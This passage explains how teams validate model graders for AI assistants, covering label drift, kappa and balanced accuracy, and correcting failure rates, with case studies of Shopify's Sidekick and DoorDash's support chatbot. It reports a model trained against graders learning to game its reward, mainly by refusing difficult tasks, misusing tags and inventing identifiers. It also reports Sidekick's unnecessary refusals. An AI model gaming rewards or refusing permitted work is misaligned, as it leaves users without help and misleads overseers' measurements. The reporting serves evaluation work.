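Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, tried giving people better criteria from the start. Their tool, Attune, compares records in pairs and derives a list of criteria from the comparisons. Eight experts who used it rarely returned to the list after a first check. One, who was scoring student essays, said that without such a list "it is easy to be harsh for the first couple essays". Criteria drawn from the data may be more stable, but the experts worked for at most 40 minutes and labelled only three to eight records each. Several also deleted criteria and added them back with new definitions,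 which looks a lot like drift.

A reasonable precaution is to have an expert write down a few firm requirements before reading any outputs. The list should be short because Husain and Shankar warn that detailed marking schemes make reviewers overlook other problems. The team should not relax a requirement later only because the model keeps breaking it.

### Accurate by an outdated rule

Drift matters for graders because a team measures a grader's accuracy against labels the team collected earlier. Suppose a developer labels 100 of the tweet outputs and relaxes the proper-noun rule halfway through. In each half, ten outputs contain one common noun among several proper nouns. The developer marks the ten in the first half bad and the ten in the second half good.

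Suppose two graders differ only on this rule. The one that enforces the old rule perfectly matches all the early labels but gets ten of the later ones wrong, while the one that enforces the new rule perfectly gets ten of the early ones wrong. Both score 90%, so the score doesn't help the team choose the grader it wants. If the developer had labelled all 100 outputs before changing the rule, the outdated grader would score 100% and the one the team wants only 80%.

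A team that kept the outdated grader would then see a fifth of its outputs marked as failures, although the team no longer objected to any of those outputs. Statistical methods can correct a failure rate for a grader's known errors, but not if the labels used to measure those errors follow an old rule. Putting one expert in charge, as Husain and Shankar advise, removes disagreements between reviewers, but that expert's standards can still change within a week.

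### Relabelling and keeping versions

The direct fix is to recheck the old labels whenever a criterion changes, as teachers do when they revise a marking scheme partway through a pile of essays. At a minute each, 100 labels take an hour and forty minutes, and the team has to repeat this after every change. Rereading only the outputs that the new rule might affect can save time, but it requires a separate label for each criterion, which four of the nine EvalGen participants asked for. With four criteria, that means four judgements per output instead of one.

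A team can check whether relabelling is worthwhile by labelling 20 of its oldest outputs again without looking at the original labels. If several labels change, that would be a good reason to redo the rest.

A team can also store the criterion's wording with each label, then measure a grader only against labels made under the current version. This takes little work to set up, but each change to the wording leaves fewer usable labels. *LLJ Cards* (2026) proposes a similar record for research that uses model graders, covering the criteria, their definitions and how the researchers validated any new ones.

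Keeping each version of the grader also helps a team interpret a sudden change in scores. *Who Drifted* (2026) imitated an unannounced change of standards by giving the same model a stricter scoring prompt, which told it to choose the lower of two adjacent scores when in doubt. The lower scores could easily be mistaken for a decline in the assistant. Scoring a fixed set of old outputs with both versions of the grader would reveal the real cause, since those outputs haven't changed.

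Rewriting a criterion in a model grader's prompt may not change how it grades. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health questions with marking criteria, and reversed the meaning of the criteria. A grader that followed the new criteria would have reversed every verdict, but the grader tested did so for only 16.8% of responses from the model Gemma and 32.2% of those from LLaMA. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty because a small model wrote them, although the researchers checked them by hand. After changing a criterion, a team should test the grader on outputs whose correct label has changed, because the other outputs can't show whether the edit worked.

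### When qualified people disagree

Many qualities have no single correct label for each output under the current rule, although relabelling assumes they do. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three collections of human ratings from software engineering. In one, six people rated 400 commit messages, the short notes programmers attach to code changes, from 0 to 4. When rating how well a message described the change, all six gave the same score for only 8.5% of messages, and for nearly half, their scores were at least two points apart.

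Researchers usually reduce such ratings to a median and treat it as the right answer. This can make a model grader look better than people, because a median smooths out individual quirks and so is easier to match than another person's score. The grader may agree with the median more than the raters agree with each other for that reason alone.

He and colleagues made the comparison fairer by holding out one rater at a time and measuring how well that person agreed with the median of the rest. By this standard, the best grader from each of the three original studies scored below the human baseline overall. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, brought no consistent improvement. A team can use the same method to set a realistic target. If a careful person matches the pooled label 78% of the time, a grader that matches it 80% of the time is doing well.

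*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three sources of disagreement: legitimate differences of interpretation, lapses of attention, and the effect of making people choose a single answer. Suppose a leasing manager and a model grader would each accept either "pass" or "fail" for a slightly brusque reply. If the manager picks "fail" and the grader picks "pass", the team records an error even though the two agree on which answers are acceptable.

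They prefer adding a "maybe" option, with a clear rule that raters must use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Where that isn't possible, they suggest letting raters select every answer that seems reasonable and comparing those sets. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Choosing a grader by the usual single-answer method gave results up to 31% worse than choosing it by their method. That figure rests partly on simulation, because the existing datasets didn't record which other answers the human raters would have accepted.

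Raters have to think harder to select every reasonable answer than to select one, and a team needs more than one rater to find out where people disagree. If three people read 100 outputs, the team pays for 300 judgements. Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting both kinds of rating on about 100 outputs recovered most of the benefit for a larger set that had only single answers.

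## Shopify's Sidekick and the checking of model graders against experts

Shopify, whose software runs online stores, gives its merchants an assistant called Sidekick. When a merchant asks which customers are from Toronto, Sidekick queries the store's data, applies the filter and shows the result. It can also fill in product forms and build customer lists for marketing. McNamara, Lafferty and Garner of Shopify described the system in a July 2025 conference talk, *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems*. In a written version, Shopify reported how closely its model graders matched its own experts before and after tuning, and what went wrong when it used the graders to train a model.

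### Labels from real conversations

Shopify used to test Sidekick against "golden" datasets, which are examples that staff select and edit by hand. These datasets cover only the requests that staff thought of. Shopify replaced them with what it calls ground truth sets, sampled from real merchant conversations. At least three product experts label the conversations on several criteria. Shopify measures how well the experts agree, then rewrites the instructions for its model graders until the graders' judgments resemble the experts'.

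Ordinary code can do only part of this grading. Shopify found that an assistant with more than about 50 tools can do the same task in several ways. A test that expected one exact series of tool calls would therefore fail good replies.

### What kappa adds to plain accuracy

Shopify reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. In this invented example, an expert and a grader judged the same 100 conversations.

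| | Expert: failure | Expert: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Grader passes | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 16 + 76 = 92 of the 100 conversations. Each marks 20% as failures. If they did so at random, both would mark a failure 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both would mark a pass 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.92 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.75.

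Accuracy alone can make a useless grader look excellent. OpenAI gives the example of a grader that always answers "pass". If 95% of outputs are fine, this grader is 95% accurate but misses every failure. Its chance agreement with an expert who passes 95% of outputs is also 95%, so its kappa is zero.

Shopify's graders started at a kappa of 0.02, barely better than chance. After Shopify repeatedly rewrote their prompts, they reached 0.61, compared with 0.69 between the human experts. This is a large improvement, but Shopify doesn't give the number of conversations or say whether it held any out while rewriting the prompts. With 100 conversations, half of them failures, sampling error alone would put a kappa of 0.61 anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.77, so the remaining gap to the experts could be due to chance. If Shopify tuned and scored the graders on the same labels, 0.61 is also too high.

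Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common failures are. The grader in the table flags 16 of the 20 failures, a true positive rate (TPR) of 80%, and passes 76 of the 80 acceptable conversations, a true negative rate (TNR) of 95%. If only 5% of conversations were failures, a grader with the same two rates would have a kappa of 0.55. Shopify's values of 0.61 and 0.69 are therefore comparable only if they come from the same conversations.

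Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) show in *Balanced Accuracy* how this can lead a team to choose the wrong grader. They compared two graders on 1,000 outputs, of which 8.3% were violations. The kappa values here are calculated from their counts.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 76% | 57% |
| True negative rate | 85% | 92% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
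| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |

Accuracy and kappa both favor B, which misses 36 of the 83 violations. Balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, favors A. Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy because it reflects how well a grader preserves a real difference between two versions of a system. The difference in flagged rates is the true difference in failure rates multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1, a quantity called Youden's J. If a new prompt cuts the true failure rate by ten points, A's flagged rate falls by about six points and B's by about five.

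The choice matters less here than it appears from the table. B's flagged rate also varies less from one sample to the next, so the two graders need about the same number of conversations to detect a given improvement. A team that plans to read every flagged conversation might reasonably choose B, because its flags are right 41% of the time, compared with 32% for A. In 100,000 simulated choices among three graders, choosing by balanced accuracy found the best one 75.2% of the time, and choosing by plain accuracy found it 67.5% of the time.

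### Is human agreement a ceiling?

Shopify treats the agreement between its experts as the theoretical maximum for a grader, but a grader can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. For example, two experts who are each right on 80% of pass-or-fail questions and make their mistakes independently agree with each other on 68% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A grader that is right on 95% of questions, and whose mistakes are independent of theirs, agrees with each expert on 77% (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2).

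Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the rule with simulated annotators who labelled items somewhat unpredictably. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 of these labels and compared it with both annotators on 100 new items. Over 100 repetitions, the classifier's average kappa with the annotators was about 0.35, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.16. The classifier did better because it always chose the more likely label, whereas each annotator sometimes chose the other one. Richie and colleagues also point to 20 real systems in earlier papers that beat human agreement. The advantage can disappear when the model lacks information that the annotators use, so a Sidekick grader that couldn't see a store's data might well fall short of experts who could.

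As a final check on a grader, Shopify replaces it with a human in some randomly chosen conversations. If it's difficult to tell which verdicts came from the human, Shopify trusts the grader. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar swap into a formal test. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures whether the three labels still agree as well as before, repeating this over many random resamples. The grader passes only if the data show that disagreement has risen by less than a set margin, 10% by default. A poor grader is therefore unlikely to pass just because the sample is small, which could happen in Shopify's check as described.

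Omar and colleagues ran the test with 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 pairings, and in 49 of those 71, agreement was higher with the model's label than with human labels alone, which is good evidence against a ceiling. But the results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed on one dataset, and none passed on four others. One of those four was about loneliness. Its human annotators agreed almost perfectly (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90), and swapping in the best model's labels lowered agreement to 0.61. High human agreement can therefore make a weak grader easier to detect. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an average pairwise correlation of 0.967 among nine people's ratings of model responses, so inconsistency among the humans is unlikely to explain a grader's disagreement with them.

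Closer agreement with annotators doesn't prove that a grader is more accurate, because the grader may share their biases. Omar and colleagues could check this on one image dataset with independently known answers. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical human, eight passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. They also found that about 100 items are often enough for the test.

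A team that stops tuning at the human figure may therefore stop too early. The human figure can also be so low that almost any grader can reach it. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the swap test, warns that someone could justify a grader by comparing it with deliberately weak annotators.

In a 2026 account of its training loop, Shopify still calls expert agreement "the judge's ceiling", but it gives sensible advice on measuring that agreement. The two best experts label 25 random conversations without seeing each other's answers. If their kappa is around 0.2, the marking criteria are ambiguous, and the experts should meet and rewrite them before anyone builds a grader. Twenty-five conversations are enough to reveal criteria that bad but too few to set a target, since a measured kappa of 0.7 could reflect a true value anywhere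 from about 0.4 to nearly 1.

### Tuning a grader without fooling yourself

OpenAI advises teams to split their labelled examples into three parts. About 20% form a training set, from which the team picks a few clear passes and failures to put in the grader's prompt. Another 40% form a validation set. The team runs the grader on it, reads the cases where the grader and the expert disagree, and revises the instructions. The last 40% are held out to measure the two rates.

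Failures are often scarce. If a team labels 100 random conversations and 5% are failures, the held-out set will contain about two of them, and the measured TPR can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The team needs to find more failures for the test, and adding them won't distort either rate, because the TPR uses only the failures and the TNR only the acceptable replies. Even with 40 held-out failures, a grader that catches 32 could have a true TPR anywhere from about 65% to 90%.

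It also matters how the team finds the extra failures. If it collects them from conversations that the current grader flagged, the failures that the grader misses never enter the set, and the TPR will look much better than it is. The experts therefore have to read some conversations that the grader passed as well. (Their criteria may also drift during all this labelling.)

Pass-or-fail labels make these calculations simple. With a scale from 1 to 5, the team has to decide whether a 3 is a failure, and two experts who both give a 3 may disagree about that. Shopify dismisses graders that simply ask a model to rate something from 0 to 10. With numerical scores, teams are also more likely to measure agreement by correlation, which ignores a constant difference between the grader and the expert. A grader that always scores one point higher than the expert correlates perfectly with the expert,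 even though it never gives the same score.

A scale can still be useful where quality varies by degree. Shopify's later criteria use scores, with a concrete description of what each score means. Shopify also recommends several small graders over one large one, so that a changed score is easier to interpret.

### Correcting the failure rate

Once a team knows the two rates, it can correct the grader's count. Call the true failure rate F. The grader flags a share TPR of the failures and, by mistake, a share 1 − TNR of the acceptable replies:

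flagged rate = F × TPR + (1 − F) × (1 − TNR)

Collecting the terms in F gives

flagged rate = F × (TPR + TNR − 1) + (1 − TNR)

and solving for F gives

true failure rate = (flagged rate + TNR − 1) ÷ (TPR + TNR − 1)

If a grader with a TPR of 0.80 and a TNR of 0.95 flags 12% of conversations, the estimated failure rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.75, or 9.3%. In 1,000 conversations, the grader would correctly flag about 75 of the 93 failures and wrongly flag about 45 of the 907 acceptable conversations.

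The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted it to model graders and showed that the raw count can be too high or too low. With these two rates, it is too high when fewer than 20% of replies fail and too low when more do. At exactly 20%, as in the first table, the misses and false alarms cancel out. If a grader with these rates flagged only 4% of replies, the estimate would be negative, and Lee and colleagues set such estimates to zero. A team that gets a negative estimate should recheck its rates.

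The corrected figure is less certain than it looks. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, Lee and colleagues give its variance as

[flagged × (1 − flagged) ÷ n + F² × TPR × (1 − TPR) ÷ m₁ + (1 − F)² × TNR × (1 − TNR) ÷ m₂] ÷ (TPR + TNR − 1)²

where n is the number of conversations the grader scored, and m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of labelled failures and labelled acceptable replies. With 1,000 scored conversations and 100 labels of each kind, the estimate of 9.3% has a margin of about six points either way. Most of that comes from uncertainty about the TNR, because most replies are acceptable and a small error in the false-alarm rate affects all of them. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling about ten examples of each kind first, then using the early results to decide which kind to collect more of.

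A team could skip the grader and have experts label 200 random conversations. At a 9.3% failure rate, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, smaller than the corrected estimate's with the same number of labels. This would also be less work, since finding 100 failures would require reading over 1,000 random conversations. Lee and colleagues worked out when using a grader gives a more precise estimate than expert labels alone. If the TPR and TNR are equal, both must exceed about 85% even in the most favorable case, when half of all replies fail. At a 9% failure rate, both must exceed about 93%. None of the seven models they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

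Many teams that need to measure the failure rate only once would do better with 200 expert labels than with a model grader. A grader can score every conversation and every new version, but this is useful only if its error rates stay the same.

### When the error rates move

The correction still works when failures become more common. If merchants start asking harder questions and the failure rate rises from 9% to 15%, the TPR and TNR still apply, as long as the failures are of the same kinds. Lee and colleagues found that several other corrections become biased in this situation.

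A change to the assistant is more dangerous, because it may change the kinds of failure. For example, a new prompt might remove the obvious mistakes but introduce an equal number of subtle ones. The true failure rate would still be 9.3%, but the grader would now catch only half the failures, so it would flag 9.2% of conversations instead of 12%. Using the old rates, the team would calculate a failure rate of 5.6% and wrongly announce that the new prompt had removed 40% of the failures.

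Known biases of model graders can cause the same problem. Model graders tend to give higher scores to longer answers and to answers from their own model family. When they compare two answers, the order can change the verdict. A prompt that makes Sidekick wordier could raise its score without helping merchants.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case with real models. He compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as the grader. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The grader could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (its J was 0.09) but did better on Qwen's (0.38). Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same grader error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

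So the correction made a wrong answer worse and more convincing. It divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Measuring separate rates for each model gave an interval too wide to be useful. A different method starts from expert labels on each model's own answers and uses the grader only to refine them. It at least got the direction right, although it put Gemma about 15 points ahead. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values, before trusting any corrected comparison. That isn't always enough, because on maths questions the difference in J was small and the shared correction still showed a clear winner between two models that were practically tied.

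A team running an evaluation flywheel therefore needs to label a fresh sample after each substantial change to the assistant, including some replies that the grader passed. Changes to the grader need the same care. Dropbox's *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* reports that changing the grader's model, or even making small edits to its prompt, risked making the grader worse.

### When the grader became the reward

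Shopify also used its graders to train a model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model produces several answers to the same request, a reward system scores them, and training makes answers like the best-scoring ones more likely. Shopify's reward system used code to check whether an answer was technically valid and model graders to judge its meaning.

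The model learned to earn high scores without doing the work. When a task was difficult, it explained why it couldn't help instead of trying. It also misused customer tags, the free-form labels that merchants attach to customers. When asked for customers whose status was "enabled", it searched for a tag containing that word, though Shopify stores status in a separate account field. The merchant would have received only the customers with that tag, if there were any. The model also invented identifiers and used values that the system doesn't recognise.

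A TPR measured before training is a poor predictor of this. If a grader misses 20% of failures, those failures may be scattered and not affect the overall comparison. But training rewards them as successes, so the model produces more of them and the TPR falls. Error rates also shift after a prompt change, but training itself pushes them toward more missed failures.

Shopify updated its code checks and its graders to recognise these tricks. Syntax validation accuracy rose from about 93% to 99%, though Shopify doesn't explain whether this is the share of answers that were valid or the share that the checks classified correctly. The average correlation between graders and humans rose from 0.66 to 0.75. After the fixes, the quality of whole conversations matched that of Shopify's supervised baseline, a model trained on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning, with all the repairs it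 required, had therefore produced no measured gain over the simpler method, although Shopify presents the match as its most important result.

### Teaching Sidekick when to refuse

In a 2026 article, Shopify described the Sidekick component that turns a merchant's request into a customer list. The component had never learned to refuse requests it couldn't fulfill. If a merchant asked for customers who are doctors, it wrote a query that returned nobody, because Shopify doesn't store occupations. The merchant would conclude that no doctors shopped there. The component's training data consisted of tens of thousands of successful queries from live use, with no refusals.

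Experts labelled about 600 ordinary requests and 602 that the component should refuse. Simply adding these to the old data helped little, since similar requests now appeared with opposite labels. Shopify then had four models review the whole collection, and it changed a label only when all four agreed on both the verdict and the reason. This raised the component's evaluation score from 0.762 to 0.798. (Shopify also reports a rise from 0.619, but part of that gain came from adding any refusals at all.)

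Each of the four models had a kappa above 0.75 with the expert labels. But Shopify took the examples in the models' prompts from the same expert dataset and doesn't mention setting any of it aside for the measurement. Requiring all four models to agree is also less strict than it sounds, because they may make the same mistakes.

In a manual check, the new component refused impossible requests correctly 86.3% of the time, with a false positive rate of 4.6%. If the second figure is the share of legitimate requests it refused, wrong refusals would outnumber correct ones when impossible requests are rare. With 20 impossible requests in every 1,000, for example, the component would refuse about 17 of them and about 45 requests it could have answered. Toloka, which supplies Shopify's expert labels, reports that unnecessary refusals were one of two main failure types in Sidekick's segmentation and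 analytics skills. In its example, the assistant broke down transactions by both location and payment type, then refused a follow-up and asked the merchant to choose one of the two. Toloka sells this kind of analysis and gives no counts, so its account is only weak evidence that the problem persisted.

### A benchmark tie and a 35% gap

Shopify's work on Flow, its tool for automating store tasks, provides the best comparison between test scores and what merchants did. Shopify trained a smaller model to build these automations from plain-English requests. The feature was new and had no conversations to sample, so the team wrote 300 test examples by hand. On this test, the new model matched the existing agent, which ran on another company's model with a prompt. When Shopify then gave the new model 1% of live traffic, merchants switched on its automations 35% less often than the existing agent's.

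The hand-written examples did not cover much of what merchants wanted, such as editing existing automations, setting up emails and connecting outside services. Shopify built a new grader, tuned it on human labels for hundreds of conversations and used it to find the model's weak areas. Email automations accounted for 25% of failures and varied conditions for 16%. The team added training examples for these, and Shopify reports that it closed the gap in two weeks. The model now handles most of Flow's live requests in Sidekick, at 68% lower cost.

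Shopify improved the model against the grader's score and watched the activation rate for signs of harm. It didn't optimize for the activation rate because merchants have many reasons for not switching on an automation. That is reasonable, but the published chart of Flow's progress shows the grader's score, and Shopify doesn't give the final activation rate. Shopify also uses the grader to help choose which conversations go into the weekly retraining. If the grader misses some kind of error, the model can learn to make that error while its score on the chart keeps rising.

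The newest version of the loop relies on graders even more. In the July 2026 talk *Model Optimization Flywheel*, McNamara, Mazza-Anthony and Sun called graders based on human labels the "canonical metrics" for prompt changes, training and regressions. For the agent that answers questions about a store's data, a grader picks out bad conversations, approves the repaired versions for training and supplies the reward for GRPO. Shopify estimates this cut the cost of serving the agent by 96%, from about $27 million a year to $1 million. It also says the agent's quality now exceeds that of the best general models, but gives no scores.

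Shopify recommends two checks that don't depend on the grader's agreement with experts. One is to run the grader on past A/B tests and see whether it gives higher scores to the versions that did better with users. This needs a fair number of tests, since random guessing would get three out of three right one time in eight. The other is to deliberately make one behavior worse, such as by having the assistant give up on merchants' goals, and confirm that the score for that behavior drops. This would be particularly useful against the refusals that GRPO once rewarded. Shopify doesn't report how its own graders did on either check.

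## DoorDash's support chatbot and synthetic test conversations

Shopify's 300 hand-written tests for Flow missed much of what merchants wanted. A language model can write thousands of tests for a few dollars. These synthetic tests range from single questions to whole conversations in which one model plays the customer. DoorDash, a US delivery company, uses simulated conversations to test changes to its support chatbot before releasing them to customers and couriers.

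DoorDash's earlier support system used decision trees, and an engineer who changed one branch could trace the effects. Engineers can't do this with a prompt change, so for a long time DoorDash released changes to a small share of users, often 1%, and had staff read the transcripts. Gong and Bamba (2026), in *Inside DoorDash’s one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots*, describe this method as slow and poorly suited to rare problems, since the team could study such a problem only when a customer happened to have it.

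### Why asking for 100 examples gives near-duplicates

OpenAI warns that asking a model for as many test cases as the team wants often produces a homogeneous set. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) asked GPT-5-mini for five exam questions 200 times, clearing the conversation between requests. Of the questions in the last 50 batches, 34% were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50. The rate was 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 4% for packaging ideas, so the amount of repetition depends heavily on the subject.

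According to *PRISM* (2026), repeated samples from a model keep returning to a few familiar kinds of answer. A team testing a support chatbot might get 50 polite customers who all complain about a late dinner. One cause is that each request starts with a blank conversation, so the model can't avoid what it wrote last time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points to another, typicality bias. Human raters tend to prefer familiar text, and models pick up this preference when developers train them on those ratings.

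Filtering helps only to a limited extent. When Lingo and Chhajer discarded every idea too similar to an earlier one, the measured duplication necessarily fell to zero, because the filter and the measurement used the same similarity threshold. The number of distinct clusters among the packaging ideas is more informative. Filtering alone left 9 clusters, while prompts that also listed recent ideas to avoid and neglected categories to fill produced 17 to 19. These counts change with the clustering settings, and some come from a single run, but the difference makes sense because a filter can't add ideas that the model never produced.

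Researchers disagree about how similar language models' outputs are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that even different models give very similar answers to open-ended prompts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, replied that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt. They left open whether the wider effect is real but found that changing the prompt reliably raised diversity, which is the finding that matters to someone writing tests.

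### Combining dimensions

OpenAI recommends choosing a few dimensions along which requests vary and generating cases for each combination. For its leasing assistant, it suggests three channels (voice, chat and text), three intents (booking a tour, maintenance and general questions) and two personas (a prospective resident and an agency). That gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. The team then asks the model to write cases for each one, such as a text message from a prospective resident who wants a tour. This prevents all the cases from being about tours, although the model can still repeat itself within a combination.

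The next step is perturbation, which means altering a finished case to make it harder. The team might add irrelevant details, spelling mistakes or slang. They should then check that the expected answer still holds, since some changes, such as a typo in a date, may alter what the renter is asking for.

A grid like this is good for finding failures but poor for estimating how often they happen. Suppose the assistant fails on 20% of tour requests and 5% of everything else. If each intent gets a third of the test cases, the measured failure rate is 10%. If 60% of real requests are about tours, the true rate is 14%. If the assistant already has live traffic, the team can correct for this by weighting each combination by its share of that traffic. Like Shopify's old golden datasets, the grid also leaves out any kind of request that nobody on the team thought of.

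Both steps have forerunners in older software for testing language models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which gives testers a list of language abilities to check, such as handling negation, and templates that turn one sentence into hundreds. In the study, 18 practitioners spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 serious bugs, those with the list found 5.5, and those with the list and the templates found 6.2. The templates raised the number of cases per test from 5 to 198 but the number of bugs only slightly, so most of the benefit came from knowing what to vary, though each group had only six people. A Microsoft team also used CheckList on its own commercial product, which it had already tested extensively, and found many new bugs in about five hours. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging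 of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, which has a language model propose the tests. AdaTest runs them on the system and shows a person the most likely failures, and the person's choices guide the next round. Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Twenty-four people with no technical background found about ten times as many with AdaTest as when they wrote their own tests, though they always used AdaTest second, after some practice.

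### Turning a transcript into a test

DoorDash starts from its archive of real support conversations. A language model turns a transcript into one scenario, which records the customer's story, traits such as "polite, detail-oriented, frustrated", the type of problem, any signs that the customer wanted a human, and how the case was resolved. An engineer who doubts a test can look up the conversation behind it. If DoorDash samples the transcripts at random, each problem will appear in the tests about as often as customers have it, which a grid of dimensions doesn't ensure.

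But an archive contains only problems that customers have already had, so testing a new refund policy requires invented cases. In *Build Evals That Actually Matter*, a talk about support agents at the ride-hailing company Lyft, Ung and Sharma (2026) combine the two methods by changing some of the details in historical conversations. In their slides, they also recommend generating more cases than needed and filtering out the bad ones.

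In DoorDash's tests, a second model plays the customer. It receives the story and traits, along with an opening based on real conversations, and generates the rest. After each reply from the chatbot, it checks whether the chatbot has dealt with the problem and whether the conversation is repeating itself. Based on this, it may give more information, push back or ask for a human. For targeted checks, engineers can give it a script instead.

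The chatbot normally uses other software to look up orders and issue refunds. During a test, those requests go to mocks, stand-ins that return prepared answers. DoorDash often builds a mock from the data of the original delivery and shifts the times so that an old order looks current. For refunds, a small stand-in service follows rules for cases such as suspected fraud or an expensive order, so DoorDash can test these cases without moving any money. But mocks fail only in the ways someone has written into them. If the real refund service sometimes times out, the tests won't show how the chatbot responds until an engineer adds that case.

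When the conversation ends, model graders mark it pass or fail on criteria written for that type of request. By January 2026, DoorDash had more than 50 of these graders and could run over 200 conversations in less than five minutes.

### Three cookies and the pulled pork

DoorDash published one of these conversations. In the scenario, a customer's order arrived without three cookies and the pulled pork. The customer had tried to report the missing items, but the report was under review, and the store didn't answer the phone.

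The simulated customer explained all this in one message. The chatbot checked the order and offered $55 in credits, a $55 refund, or a new delivery with $10 in credits. The customer then asked whether the credits could be used immediately and how they differed from the refund. The chatbot answered neither question and listed the same three options again. The customer chose the refund, asked for confirmation that it covered the missing items, and thanked the chatbot.

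The conversation failed four of its eight checks. The graders passed the chatbot's decision about escalation, its identification of the problem, its empathy and its avoidance of hallucinations (statements with no basis in the data or the policy). They failed it for being verbose, repetitive and robotic, and for taking an action that broke policy. The repetition is obvious in the transcript. The policy failure is the most serious of the four, but DoorDash doesn't publish the grader's reason for it. An engineer would need that reason to fix the problem or to find out that the grader was wrong.

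The example also suggests that the simulated customer was not fully realistic. The original customer, quoted in the scenario, wrote that the app "said it was under review idk why". The simulated customer wrote in complete, punctuated sentences and said "Thanks for the options", even though its instructions described it as frustrated.

In a second example, engineers used a script about an order that never arrived. The chatbot offered $18 as a refund or as credits, and the customer asked for the refund. The chatbot issued credits instead, apologised when the customer objected, and said it couldn't reverse them. DoorDash doesn't say whether the chatbot chose the wrong option or the mock returned the wrong result, and it doesn't give the graders' verdicts. A model grader that looked mainly at tone might well pass this conversation. Lyft checks for such mistakes with ordinary code that compares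 the agent's tool calls with the action the scenario requires.

### Cutting hallucinations by 90%

*A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes one full cycle. It began when people read conversations from the early launches of DoorDash's chatbot and noticed that it had trouble with the large amount of data it received about each case. It would misread a field or offer the customer a policy that didn't exist.

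The team wrote a pass-or-fail grader for hallucinations. DoorDash tunes each grader against human labels before relying on it. The team also built test scenarios from the conversations that had gone wrong, then ran the existing chatbot on them to get a baseline.

The team suspected that the raw logs, which the chatbot needed to work out what had happened, distracted it when it wrote its reply. So the engineers added a step that condenses the results of all the tool calls into a structured summary, which they called the case state. Some early versions left out details that the chatbot needed, and others were still too cluttered. The team tried dozens of summary formats and prompts, running the simulations and reading the failures each time.

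DoorDash reports that hallucinations in simulation fell by 90% and that the result "carried over into production". It doesn't publish the hallucination rate before or after the change in either setting, so the rate could have dropped from 50% of conversations to 5%, or from 2% to 0.2%. DoorDash also leaves out the number of scenarios, the results of the A/B test that normally follows a simulation, and how often the grader agreed with people.

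The size of the improvement is also uncertain because the team tried so many versions on the same scenarios. Suppose 30 versions all hallucinate in 10% of conversations, and the team tests each on 100 scenarios. By luck alone, the best will typically show a rate of about 4%, which looks like a 60% improvement. A 90% fall is probably too large to be due to luck alone, unless the set of scenarios was very small, but the true improvement may well be smaller than the reported one. DoorDash doesn't mention testing on held-out scenarios, which would correct for this.

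The live result is therefore the most valuable part of the account, but it is also the least detailed. DoorDash monitors live conversations with the same graders it uses in simulation, so any invented policy that the hallucination grader misses will be left out of both the live and simulated figures.

### What 46% and 44% show

DoorDash's main evidence that its simulated customers are realistic comes from questions about order status. Of these conversations, 46% of 302 simulated ones and 44% of 175 live ones ended with a transfer to a human. The simulated conversations took five minutes to run, compared with seven hours to collect the live ones. Gong and Bamba conclude that the simulator produced representative conversations.

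The match is less precise than it looks. The 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 302 + 0.44 × 0.56 ÷ 175) = 0.093

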